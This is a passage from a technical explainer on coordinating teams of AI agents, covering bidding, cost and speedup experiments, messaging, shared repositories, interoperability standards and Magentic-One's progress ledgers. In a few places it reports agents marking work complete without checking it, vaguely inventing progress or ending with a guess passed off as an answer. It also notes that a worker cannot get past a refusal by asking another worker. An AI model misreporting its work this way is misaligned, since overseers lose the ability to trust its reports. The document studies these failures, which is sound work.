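| All three agents answer and vote | 77.1% | 2,100 |
| MetaCogAgent | 82.4% | 1,382 |

The system scored 78.1% without the agents' own ratings and 79.2% with fixed track records, so using the ratings and updating the track records both seem to help. Each score comes from a single run and is uncertain by about three points, so it is hard to tell which matters more. The agents passed on 10.5% of easy tasks and 41.5% of hard ones, so the scores varied with difficulty.

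The comparison favours MetaCogAgent because, after each task, the system was told whether its answer was right, usually from an answer key, and updated its records. The other methods had no such help, and a planner doing real work rarely has an answer key. Without these updates, MetaCogAgent's lead over simple voting shrinks to 2.1 points, which could be chance. The agents were also all GPT-4 with different instructions, so the test provides little evidence about teams whose members run on different models.

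### Bidding for work

With bidding, workers apply for sub-tasks. The idea goes back to *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), which used it to share work among a network of computers without central control. Any computer could manage one task while carrying out another.

1. **Announcement.** The manager of a task sends the other computers a short description of it. The message also gives the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline.
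2. **Ranking.** Each computer checks whether it meets the conditions and ranks the task against others it has heard about.
3. **Bid.** A computer that becomes idle bids on the task it prefers and supplies the requested information.
4. **Award.** The manager can accept a satisfactory bid at once or wait for more. The award includes the data needed to start.
5. **Work and report.** The contractor sends interim or final results. It can also split the task and announce the pieces, which makes it their manager. If the original manager cancels the contract, all the subcontracts end too.

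Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic. Some computers, the managers, had plenty of processing power but no sensors, so they announced that they needed signal data from computers with sensors in their area. The bidders replied with their positions and a list of their sensors. Both sides could apply their own criteria. Each manager selected for different types of sensors spread across its area, while each bidder favored the nearest manager.

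If no agent bids, the manager can ask why. If the agents are busy, it waits and repeats the announcement. If none of them meets the conditions, it may have to loosen the conditions. If a contractor fails, the manager announces the task again. Smith also let a manager award a task directly if it already knew the right contractor. Most planners today are in that position because they start their own workers and know what each one can do.

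*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the protocol to language models, with bids that state the expected time, the resources needed and the worker's confidence. These bids are less reliable than the ones in Smith's network, which reported a computer's position and sensors, because a language model's confidence is a self-assessment.

The experiments by Zhou and colleagues show how much this matters. Their planner splits a question into steps, and each model's bid for a step is

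$$p^{\gamma} - \beta \times \text{cost}$$

Here $p$ is the model's adjusted confidence, and the cost combines the model's price and speed. A larger $\beta$ favours cheap, fast models. The exponent $\gamma$ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes small differences between very confident models matter less.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Bids on raw confidence | Bids on adjusted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
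| AIME 2025 (30 competition maths problems) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers and their figures) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (maths problems with pictures) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

Bidding on raw confidence did worse than a single model on four of the five benchmarks. Bidding on adjusted confidence did better than the single model on all five, though the gain on SciCode was negligible. Some of the improvement came from splitting the questions, which accounted for half of the 3.8-point gain on MMLU-Pro.

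The largest gain was on SPIQA, where the models had different strengths. Grok was better at finding relevant material and Qwen was better at reasoning about it, and the auction assigned 81% of the searches to Grok. An auction among copies of one model would have no such differences to exploit but would still need an extra model call for every bid.

### A strong planner with cheaper workers

A team can also save money by using an expensive model as the planner and cheap models as workers. The workers tend to use most of the tokens, so their price has a large effect on the bill. A bad split can spoil every piece of the job, while a worker's mistake may spoil only its own piece. In the MMLU-Pro test, replacing the stronger planner with the weaker one lowered the score from 71.9 to 69.1, even though the same two models still bid for the steps.

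The most detailed cost comparison comes from Cursor, which makes a programming tool and had earlier used a large team of agents to build a web browser. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes the company's 2026 attempt to have agents recreate SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but not its source code or tests, and they had no internet access. Cursor graded the results with millions of database queries whose correct answers it knew, and did not tell the agents about this test.

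| Planner | Workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | \$1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | \$1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | \$2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | \$10,565 |

(The costs of the Grok and Fable runs come from Cursor's chart, as reported in The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.) After four hours, the four teams had passed between 73% and 85% of the test, and all of them eventually passed 100%. With Cursor's older coordination software, the same models scored between 11% and 77%, so the software affected quality more than the choice of models did in this experiment.

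Nearly all the savings came from the workers. The GPT-5.5 workers cost \$9,373 and the Composer workers, under an Opus planner, cost \$411, while the planners cost roughly \$1,200 and \$900 respectively. Lower token use probably saved at least as much as Composer's lower price, because the GPT-5.5 team used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus and Composer team used 2.6 billion. The Decoder, which reports these token counts, attributes the difference almost entirely to price.

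The experiment doesn't show that the planner had to be expensive, because Cursor didn't try Composer as both planner and worker. A pricier model wasn't always worth the money as a planner either. Fable 5 used far fewer planning tokens than Opus 4.8 and cost slightly less as a planner, but its workers used several times as many tokens. Its shorter plans may have left the workers with more to figure out, but Cursor ran each mixture only once, so the difference could also be chance. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on their own, at \$5,153 and \$20,057, but graded those results only informally.

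Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells agent teams, and Composer 2.5 is its own model, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports. The Decoder reports that SpaceX recently bought Cursor's parent company, and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model. The three cheapest teams therefore all used a model from Cursor or its owner. The task also suits cheap workers unusually well, because the manual specifies in detail what the program should do. Cognition's small models went wrong when their instructions were even slightly ambiguous.

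In the invented payment job, a strong model could write the shared interface and do the joint testing, which together take 4 of the 16 hours. Cheaper workers could convert the four modules if their briefs state the modules' shared design decisions.

### How much time a team can save

Two numbers limit how much faster a team can finish. The total work is the time that all the sub-tasks would take one after another. The critical path is the longest chain of sub-tasks in which each needs the result of the one before. For the payment job they are

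$$\text{total work} = 2 + 4 \times 3 + 2 = 16 \text{ hours}$$

$$\text{critical path} = 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 \text{ hours}$$

Workers have to write the interface, convert a module and test the result in that order, so the job takes at least 7 hours however many workers the planner starts. One agent would take 16 hours, so a team can be at most $16/7 \approx 2.3$ times as fast.

Amdahl's law, a standard formula from computing, gives a looser limit. If a share $p$ of the work can run in parallel, $s$ workers can speed up the job by at most

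$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Three quarters of the payment job can run in parallel, so the law would allow a speedup of 4 with unlimited workers. But the law assumes that workers can divide the parallel part as finely as they like. This job has only four modules, and with $s = 4$ the formula also gives a speedup of 2.3.

A planner takes time too. Suppose it spends half an hour on each worker, writing the brief and reading the report, and that the job waits while it does so. With $w$ workers, the time in hours is

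$$2 + 3\left\lceil \frac{4}{w} \right\rceil + 2 + 0.5w$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

| Workers | Interface and joint testing | Converting the modules | Planner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 h | 12 h | 0.5 h | 16.5 h |
| 2 | 4 h | 6 h | 1 h | 11 h |
| 3 | 4 h | 6 h | 1.5 h | 11.5 h |
| 4 | 4 h | 3 h | 2 h | 9 h |
| 5 | 4 h | 3 h | 2.5 h | 9.5 h |

Three workers are slower than two because four modules don't divide evenly among them. They convert three modules in the first three hours, and then one spends another three hours on the last module while the others have nothing to do. Two workers also need six hours, but they take up less of the planner's time. A fifth worker has no module to convert, so it only adds half an hour of planning.

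The best number of workers depends on how much time the planner needs for each one. If it needs $c$ hours per worker, two workers finish in $10 + 2c$ hours and four in $7 + 4c$, so four are faster only if $c$ is below 1.5. If $c$ is above 3, a single agent without a planner would be fastest, because it can do the whole job in 16 hours.

### What experiments show about team size

Real teams often save less time than these limits allow. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins et al., 2026) tested teams of up to five agents on sets of 20 small programming tasks. The median speed-up was 1.36 when the researchers assigned the tasks beforehand, but 0.88, slower than a single agent, when the agents chose tasks among themselves. On jobs that were mostly one long chain, the teams with assigned tasks were only 1.13 times as fast as a single agent and used 5.8 times as many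 tokens on average. The speed-ups for these teams don't include time spent assigning tasks, so they would probably have been slightly smaller if a planning agent had done the assigning.

The size of the job matters as well. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) estimates how long agents take to fix bugs in a program. With 4 modules, parallel agents took 3.5 minutes and a single agent took 2.4. With 32 modules, parallel agents took 4.1 minutes and a single agent took 15.3, though the parallel agents used about twice as many input tokens. On smaller jobs, checking can cancel out the time saved. With 8 modules, parallel agents were 1.43 times as fast as a single agent when checks were instant, but slower when checks took five minutes.

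Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, varied the number of workers under a planner. Four workers wrote better Python libraries than two or eight. With eight, the planner split the work too finely, and closely related changes often conflicted. When the task was to reproduce the methods of a research paper, using more than two workers hardly improved the results.

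Their teams improved quality but didn't save time. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a planner and four workers raised the score on the library tasks from 53.1% to 59.1%. They took 26 minutes instead of 12 and cost more than four times as much, partly because the system combined and tested the workers' changes one at a time. The timing formula for the payment job would underestimate the time if the converted modules also had to be merged and tested one at a time.

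Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tried a wider range of sizes, from 1 to 32 agents, on eight web applications such as an online shop. They kept the prompts and model the same and divided each team's total tokens by its number of agents. They describe three regimes:

- **Parallel gain:** tokens per agent fall as the team grows.
- **Coordination-efficient:** tokens per agent reach their lowest level, at about eight agents for most of the applications.
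- **Coordination-dominated:** tokens per agent rise again.

This doesn't make eight the best team size, because total token use kept rising as agents joined, and a single agent used the fewest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent uses 100,000 tokens and eight agents use 400,000 in total. Tokens per agent have halved, but total use has quadrupled. Even adding an agent that did nothing would lower the average.

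The rise in average tokens per agent beyond about eight agents is some evidence of overhead, because it means each further agent added more tokens than the existing ones used on average. But Wu and colleagues don't report how team size affected speed or quality, so a team of 16 might have finished sooner or written better software than a team of eight.

They did measure both in a separate test on five web applications, which compared their coordinator-led team with Claude Code. The team completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, and used a similar number of tokens. The team took an average of 215 seconds, compared with 160 for Claude Code, though one application accounts for most of that gap.

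### Waiting for every worker, or moving on

A planner that waits for a whole group of workers to finish, as in Anthropic's 2025 research system, can consider all the results together, but the slowest worker delays the rest of the system.

The payment job loses no time this way if every module takes three hours. Suppose instead that checkout takes five hours, accounting one, and refunds and subscriptions three each, which is still 12 hours in total. If two workers have to finish each pair of modules before starting the next, they need eight hours, however the planner pairs the modules. If each worker can move on as soon as it finishes a module, they need six hours, with one converting checkout and then accounting while the other converts refunds and then subscriptions.

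The order still matters. If one worker starts with checkout and the other converts accounting, refunds and subscriptions, the work takes seven hours. Starting the longest pieces first usually avoids this, because short pieces can fill the gaps at the end.

There is also a limit on how badly moving on can turn out. If no worker is ever idle while a sub-task is ready, then at every moment either all the workers are busy or the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. Leaving out the planner's own time, $w$ workers therefore finish within

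$$\text{critical path} + \frac{\text{total work} - \text{critical path}}{w}$$

For two workers on the original payment job, this guarantees at most 11.5 hours, and the actual time is 10.

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, apply the same principle to writing software. Each file becomes available as soon as the files it depends on are complete, and the worker responsible for it can start at once. To choose who is responsible for what, the system tries to minimise

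$$\text{critical path} + \alpha \times \text{information passed between workers}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much passing information counts against saving time. The critical path here includes the time a file waits while its worker is busy with another. Closely connected files therefore tend to go to one worker, while a file that takes long to write and needs little from the others can go to a separate one.

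On one set of ten projects, this raised the share of tests passed from 56.8% to 68.1% compared with writing the files one after another. It was also 1.81 times as fast and 28% cheaper. On 18 larger projects, it was 2.1 times as fast. The timings exclude the final testing. That may partly explain why the time savings were so much larger than Geng and Neubig's.

When several sub-tasks are ready, the planner should usually start with those that hold up the most other work. Moving on quickly doesn't help if it assigns the wrong ones. Geng and Neubig ran their system twice on a library called minitorch. In one run, the planner assigned a file that many of the tests relied on, and the team passed 34.3% of the tests. In the other, the planner kept its workers busy with different files and never assigned that one, and the team passed only 8.7%.

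Keeping some sub-tasks in reserve also helps. When Mieczkowski and colleagues fixed all the assignments at the start, the slowest agent typically finished 2.6 seconds later than the average, compared with 1.4 seconds when agents could pick up unfinished tasks. These were small delays on small tasks. A planner can get the same flexibility by giving each worker its next sub-task only when it has finished the previous one. If one worker is very late, the planner can give a second worker the same sub-task and use whichever result arrives first.

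The planner sometimes has to wait, as it does before joint testing in the payment job. A researcher may also need to compare all the findings before deciding what to look for next.

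## How agents exchange messages and share work

A worker has to get its result to the planner, and it may also need to know what other workers have decided. In the invented payment job, the refunds worker has to hand over its finished code, and it and the accounting worker have to round half a cent the same way. Agent systems handle these exchanges in five main ways, and many combine several.

### A call that returns a result

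The planner can call a worker like any other tool. Anthropic's developer guide explains that in Claude Code, only a subagent's final message returns to the planner. The other workers see none of the subagent's work. The typical failure is that a worker or the planner leaves out something another worker needs. For example, an accounting worker learns how refunds are rounded only if the refunds worker mentions it and the planner passes it on.

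If the refunds worker crashes, the planner gets an error and loses any work that the worker hadn't saved. A worker that runs out of turns can do more harm, because its last message may read like a finished report. When a subagent reaches its turn limit, Anthropic's Claude Code marks the output as partial, and the planner can resume the subagent.

Total token use grows roughly in proportion to the number of workers, since each does its own work and sends one report. But all the reports end up in the planner's context window. Twenty reports of 1,000 tokens each add 20,000 tokens, which the planner rereads at every later step.

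### A shared task list

The planner can also write the sub-tasks on a list and let workers claim them. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes such a list in an experimental feature called agent teams. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and can depend on other tasks. In the payment job, no worker could claim the refunds module until the interface was complete. The harness would then unblock all four modules, and any free worker could take one. Every worker can see the tasks and their status, but not the work itself.

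Such a list doesn't require a planner. Carlini's 16 agents had none, and each claimed a task by writing a text file into a shared folder, as Rijo explains in *Agent team* (2026).

If the refunds worker stops halfway, its task may stay "in progress" indefinitely. One remedy is a lease, a claim on the task that expires unless the worker keeps renewing it. In Claude Code, a worker whose turn ends in an error from the model's servers notifies the lead, which can start a replacement. Anthropic reports that workers sometimes finish a task and forget to mark it as completed. If the refunds worker did this, joint testing would never start, even though all the code was ready.

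Reading a short list takes few tokens, so total token use still grows roughly with the number of workers. But agents can overload whatever they are checking. In one Anthropic experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second, and one run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

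### Direct messages

With direct messages, the refunds worker can tell the accounting worker that it rounds half a cent up without going through the planner, but the planner and the other two workers may never find out. The typical failure is that two workers agree privately on something another agent needed to know. For example, refunds and accounting might agree on a rounding rule while checkout uses a different one.

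In a Claude Code agent team, each worker has a mailbox, which is a file on the user's computer. Claude Code reports a message as sent only after writing it to the recipient's file, so the sender knows that the message arrived but not whether the recipient acted on it. If the recipient has stopped, a new message can restart it with its saved conversation. This doesn't work after a person closes and resumes the whole session. The lead may then try to message workers that no longer exist.

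One worker could tell another that the user has approved something. Claude Code tells the recipient that the message came from another agent, and a worker can't give permission on the user's behalf. A worker that was refused an action also can't get around the refusal by asking another worker to do it.

The number of messages can grow much faster than the team. Claude Code has no way to address everyone at once, so if each of $n$ workers tells every other worker one thing, they send $n(n-1)$ messages. That is 12 messages for four workers and 56 for eight.

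### A shared board or transcript

The refunds worker could instead post its rounding rule on a board that every agent can read. The post stays there if the worker fails, so a replacement can continue its work. But outdated posts stay too. If the worker posted that it was fixing the rounding code and then failed, other agents may leave that code alone even though no one is fixing it.

A board doesn't guarantee that agents learn from each other either. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

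The number of tokens used depends on how much each agent reads. Agents that search a board for relevant posts can keep this number low. A shared transcript uses many more tokens, because every agent rereads the whole conversation before adding to it. Microsoft's AutoGen supports group chats of this kind, in which agents speak in a fixed order or a model chooses the next speaker.

Suppose four agents discuss a job for five rounds, and each turn adds 500 tokens. The second speaker reads 500 tokens, the third reads 1,000, and the last of the 20 speakers reads 9,500. Together they read

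$$500 \times \frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 95{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

although they write only 10,000. Eight agents would take 40 turns, write 20,000 tokens and read 390,000. Doubling the team roughly quadruples the reading.

With separate contexts, each worker would reread only its own five turns, or 5,000 tokens, and the planner would read one 500-token report from each. The total would be 22,000 tokens for four workers and 44,000 for eight, so doubling the team would only double the reading. (Both totals leave out briefs, tools and files.)

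*The Harness Effect* (Sayed Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for a single agent that resends its history at every turn. The discount for recently processed text makes a shared transcript cheaper, but its cost still grows with the square of the number of turns. If the agents' prompts start with different instructions, the transcript will probably also be billed at full price once for each agent. Sayed Ali and colleagues work for Writer, which sells a harness designed to reduce such costs, though the formula doesn't depend on Writer's product.

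### A common code repository

A repository stores a project's files and a history of saved changes. The refunds worker saves its code there, and every worker with access can read it. Workers can see what changed but not necessarily why, so they may notice the rounding rule only if they read the right function. If the refunds worker fails, a replacement can continue from the last saved change.

Workers can limit their reading to the files they need. Combining their work is harder because any two workers' changes may conflict. Four workers have 6 pairs of changes that could conflict, and eight workers have 28.

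The most basic danger is that one agent overwrites another's work. Suppose the refunds and accounting workers both open the same file of functions that handle money. The refunds worker adds its rounding rule and saves the file. The accounting worker, still using the old version, makes a different change and saves its copy. The rounding rule disappears, and neither worker gets an error message.

A lock prevents this by letting only one worker change the file at a time. Locks work best when they are held briefly. Claude Code uses one to stop two workers from claiming the same task. If a worker locks a file for an hour, any other worker that needs it has to wait. If the worker fails without releasing the lock, the others may wait forever, as Cursor found with an early team of agents. Two workers can also block each other permanently if each has locked a file that the other needs.

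Another option is to let all the workers edit but reject a change if the file has changed since the worker read it. The accounting worker would get an error, read the new file and redo its change. This adds little work when conflicts are rare, but on a file that changes often, a slow worker may have to start again several times, using more tokens each time. The check also misses conflicts between different files. If the refunds worker changes the format of a table that the accounting worker reads, both can save without an error.

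Workers can also each have a separate copy of the whole project. In Claude Code, a subagent can work in a git worktree, a separate set of project files connected to the same repository. By default, Claude Code creates the worktree from the main branch, not from the planner's current version. If the planner had written the shared interface but not yet added it to the main branch, the refunds worker would start without it. The typical problem with separate copies is that they drift apart, and workers discover conflicts only when somebody combines them.

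Git, the most widely used system for this, can automatically merge changes to different parts of a file. When two workers have changed the same lines, it reports a conflict for somebody to resolve. A merge without conflicts can still produce a broken program, because Git compares text without checking what the code is meant to do, so it wouldn't catch the mix-up between cents and euros.

Anthropic's fantasy-game experiment suggests that agents have only recently become able to merge their work. Agents submitted pull requests, which are sets of changes proposed for the main version. The share they merged fell as teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, especially with older models. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both closed few of them. Many conflicted, and the agents abandoned them.

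Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged far more, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. All the games were poor, so a high merge rate is evidence of better coordination but not of a good product.

Agents can collide before they write any code. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their branch "mvp-game-loop". They were copies of one model and had started at the same time in nearly identical situations. A planner can easily prevent this by assigning branch names along with the sub-tasks.

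### Reporting up or talking sideways in Claude Code

Claude Code supports both main styles of teamwork. Its subagents report to the agent that started them, while the teammates in an agent team share a task list and message each other. Anthropic recommends subagents when only the result matters and teams when workers need to discuss their findings. For example, five teammates might each investigate a different theory of why an app exits after one message and try to disprove the others' theories.

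The difference is less clear in practice because subagents that the planner has named can also exchange messages. If agent teams are turned on, a named subagent normally becomes a teammate, so a team can form without the user asking for one. Agent teams were still experimental and off by default in November 2026, according to Rijo.

An agent team still has a lead, but the lead's control is limited. A teammate that must plan before editing sends its plan to the lead for approval, but Claude Code approves it automatically, without the lead reading it. The lead may also start doing the teammates' tasks itself, or end the job before they have finished. Teammates can't start their own teams or take over as lead.

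Subagents and teammates also differ in how they avoid file conflicts. Subagents can each have a separate working copy, but Anthropic's guide to running agents in parallel says that teammates don't get one, so the lead should give each teammate different files. A ready-made command splits one large change among 5 to 30 subagents with separate copies. Such subagents would suit the four payment modules, because the planner has already settled the decisions the modules share. Direct messages between teammates would be more useful during joint testing, when a fault in one module may explain a strange result in another.

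### What eleven coding systems use

In most coding systems, workers report to the agent above them. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven such systems. Eight have a built-in way to start workers, and a ninth, Pi, offers one as an add-on. The other two, Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent, use a single agent.

| System | What passes between planner and workers |
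|---|---|
| Claude Code | A returned result, plus notifications |
| Codex | Labelled records for starting a worker, sending a message, following up and returning a result |
| Gemini CLI | The same kind of session for local and remote workers, with the A2A standard for remote ones |
| Mistral Vibe | The worker's output, while the planner waits |
| OpenHands | A returned summary |
| Hermes | A returned summary, or a shared database board for larger teams |
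| OpenCode | The worker's final text; results from background workers arrive as if the user had sent them |
| OpenClaw | A stream of text and tool calls through the Agent Client Protocol |
| Pi, with its add-on | The worker program's output, which the planner's software reads for progress and cost |

The board in Hermes coordinates a chain of agents. One plans, several workers carry out the pieces in parallel, another checks the results, and the last combines them. The agents run as separate programs and leave structured comments in the database. Codex can also start one worker for each row of a table and require every worker to return its result in the same format, which makes the results easier to combine.

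Barbaste and colleagues interpret the spread of planners and workers as strong evidence of convergent evolution, meaning that separate developers arrived at the same design. But their study also shows a lot of copying, so the designs are less independent than they seem. For example, OpenHands has a worker tool that closely resembles Claude Code's, and Hermes bases part of its planner's instructions on OpenClaw's. The researchers also didn't measure performance, so their study shows that developers favour planner-led teams but not that these teams work better.

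### Standards for agents from different makers

A harness that starts all its own workers can use any message format it likes. Developers need a common standard when the programs come from different companies, and three standards now cover different connections:

- **MCP** (Model Context Protocol) connects an agent to tools and data.
- **A2A** (Agent2Agent) connects one agent to another.
- **ACP** (Agent Client Protocol) connects a code editor or other host program to an agent.

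Suppose the shop's payment company runs its own agent for checking refund code. Under A2A, that agent publishes a card listing its skills, its address and how to log in. The planner reads the card and sends the agent a message, and the agent creates a task with an ID. As Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), the planner can follow the task's state and receive its results, but it can't see the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan.

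| Task state | What it means for the refund check |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has received the request |
| Working | The agent is checking the code |
| Input required | The agent needs an answer, such as which test account to use |
| Authorisation required | The agent needs a login or permission |
| Completed | The check finished successfully |
| Failed | The check ended with an error |
| Cancelled | Somebody stopped the check before it finished |
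| Rejected | The agent declined the task |

A ninth state, "unspecified", covers tasks whose state is unknown. The last four states in the table are final, so if the planner wants a second check after the first is complete, it must start a new task. Sending a message to the old one produces an error.

By default, the planner's call doesn't return until the task reaches a final state or the agent needs something. This works for a five-second answer, but a 20-minute check may exceed a time limit along the connection. The planner can instead ask for an immediate reply and check the task's state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the agent a web address to notify.

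If the payment company's agent crashes, its last reported state may still be "working", so the planner needs its own time limit. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that when companies hide how their agents work, they protect their designs but make it difficult to diagnose failures and assign responsibility.

Google launched A2A in April 2025, and its first stable version appeared in March 2026. In August 2026 it joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral body that hosts open standards. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations and lists real uses, such as Huawei connecting its phone assistant to agents inside apps. Version 1.0 was still in use in November, when MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* listed it for a new release. But among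 Barbaste and colleagues' eleven systems, only Gemini CLI had built-in A2A support, and that support was experimental. For now, A2A seems to matter more between companies than inside coding tools.

MCP is much more widespread. Eight of the eleven systems support it, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports that developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. The July 2026 version removed sessions, so each request now carries everything the server needs to process it. If a tool has to keep track of earlier steps, it gives the agent an identifier to send back with the next request. An optional extension supports long-running tasks and lets the agent check their progress at intervals. A developer can also present a whole agent as an MCP tool, which the planner then calls like any other tool, without A2A. Anthropic suggests this approach for bringing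 other companies' software into a Claude Code job.

ACP came from the code editor Zed in August 2025, and the software company JetBrains joined soon afterwards, as Nuri reports in *Agent Client Protocol (ACP)* (2025). The stable version is still version 1. Since January 2026, developers have been able to register an agent once and make it available in every compatible editor, according to Zed's *The ACP Registry is Live* (2026). Six of the eleven systems support ACP, and some use it for more than connecting agents to editors. OpenHands, for example, can use it to run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable workers. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, also called ACP, is unrelated and merged into A2A in August 2025.

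None of these standards prevents two agents from making incompatible choices. A correctly formatted message can still omit a fact that the receiving agent needs.

### Facts that only one agent knows

Anthropic tested how well agents share such facts. Groups of four copies of a model had to choose between two options, for example when hiring somebody or buying a property. The facts that several agents knew favoured the wrong option, but the decisive facts, each known to only one agent, favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Each model took part in 400 episodes.

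| Who decided | How often the right option won |
|---|---|
| Four copies of Mythos 5 | About 85% |
| Four copies of one of the other models | 17–36%, depending on the model |
| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% |

Most of the groups did worse than a coin toss, which picks the right option half the time. If all four agents had voted at random, the right option would have won a majority in 31% of episodes, so several models may have gained little or nothing from the discussion. The single agent's near-perfect results show that the choice was easy once all the facts were together.

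Anthropic compares this with research on human groups, whose discussions also tend to settle on what everyone already knows. Members don't mention facts that only they have, or don't insist on them once a consensus forms. The agent groups did better with more capable models, so the problem may shrink, but even the Mythos 5 groups scored about 15 points below the single agent.

Telling agents to trust each other more could create the opposite problem, because an agent that believes every colleague will accept lies along with the decisive fact. In another experiment, an agent had to choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

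The hidden-facts test is deliberately hard because the shared facts support the wrong answer, while in ordinary work they will often support the right one. Still, the test is a reason not to treat agreement among agents as evidence that they are correct. Anthropic's documentation claims that a theory that survives a debate among teammates is much more likely to be the true cause of a bug, but gives no figures. If only one teammate has the decisive clue in its context window, the debate may settle on the wrong theory.

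A planner can avoid much of this risk by collecting facts before any worker gives an opinion. Suppose the shop has to decide whether to switch payment libraries this week. All four workers know that the standard tests pass and that the new library is cheaper, but only the refunds worker has seen one in fifty refunds on old purchases fail. In a discussion, the other three might outvote it. If the planner instead asks each worker what it found, what could go wrong and where the evidence is, the planner can check the failed refunds itself and decide with all the facts. Anthropic didn't test this arrangement, and it would fail if the refunds worker left the problem out of its report.

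## Following progress, revising the plan and checking results

Some sub-tasks will go wrong no matter how well the planner has divided and described them. The planner then has to detect the problem, find its cause, and decide whether to change the worker, the brief or the plan.

### Magentic-One's two ledgers

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that has a planner and four workers. One worker operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it. The planner keeps a task ledger, which holds the facts and the plan, and a progress ledger, which it updates every round.

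1. The planner writes down what the request already establishes, what the team must look up, what it must work out, and any educated guesses.
2. It reads the description of each worker and writes a plan that assigns every step to one of them.
3. It then answers five questions. Is the request fully satisfied? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which worker should act next? What should that worker do?
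4. If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the planner adds one to a count of stalled rounds. While the count is no higher than two, it carries on with the next instruction.
5. When the count passes two, the planner considers what went wrong and what it has learned. It updates the facts and guesses, writes a new plan and makes every worker clear its context. The rounds of questions then start again.
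6. The job ends when the planner judges the request satisfied, or when the team reaches a limit on time or attempts. The planner reviews the whole record and gives an answer or its best guess.

The count keeps the planner from abandoning a sound plan after one failed search, and from following a bad plan indefinitely. Clearing the workers' contexts lets them drop approaches that failed, but they also lose anything they learned that the planner didn't write down.

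A weakness of this design is that the planner judges progress itself, so if it wrongly believes that the team is advancing, the count never rises. Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o label the problems in the team's logs. The most common problem was agents repeating actions that had already failed, such as the same web search, which the question about repetition is meant to catch. The next most common was marking work as complete without checking it properly.

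Ending with a guess makes sense on a benchmark that penalizes a wrong answer no more than a blank one. In real work, the user may mistake the guess for a finding. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that failed work stay marked as failed or incomplete.

The measurements of the ledgers' benefit are out of date, since the experiments ran from August to October 2024, mainly on GPT-4o. Fourney and colleagues replaced the planner with a simpler one that only chose which agent should speak next. Performance on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and calculations, fell by 31%. This change removed the ledgers, planning, loop detection and explicit instructions together, so it doesn't show what the ledgers contributed by themselves. Removing workers lowered performance by 21% to 39%, so their tools mattered about as much as the planner.

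Later systems have built on the design. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) runs several such teams in parallel. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, has a stricter ledger that gives each task an ID, a description, an owner and a status. Software checks that every waiting task has an owner and that whatever is blocking it is traceable. Agents therefore can't invent progress by describing it vaguely, so the ledger depends less on the planner's judgement.

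Magentic-One's original procedure was still unreliable with a newer model. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran it with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 200 web tasks, most of them from a deliberately hard set. Magentic-One failed at least 181. AG2, whose agents work through conversation, failed at least 171 of the same tasks, so Magentic-One's ledgers gave it no visible advantage.

### Fourteen types of failure

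In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) give the best-known catalogue of such failures. They collected traces, full records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven systems, including Magentic-One and two simulated software companies, ChatDev and MetaGPT.

Six annotators read about 150 traces and built the categories from what they found. Several of them labelled the same traces separately and revised the definitions until they agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. A language model then labelled the rest, for a total of 1,642 traces. Its agreement with the human annotators was lower, at 0.77.

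The percentages below are shares of all labelled failures, and one trace can contain several. Cemri and colleagues did not record whether a planner was to blame, so the last column is an interpretation for planner-led teams.

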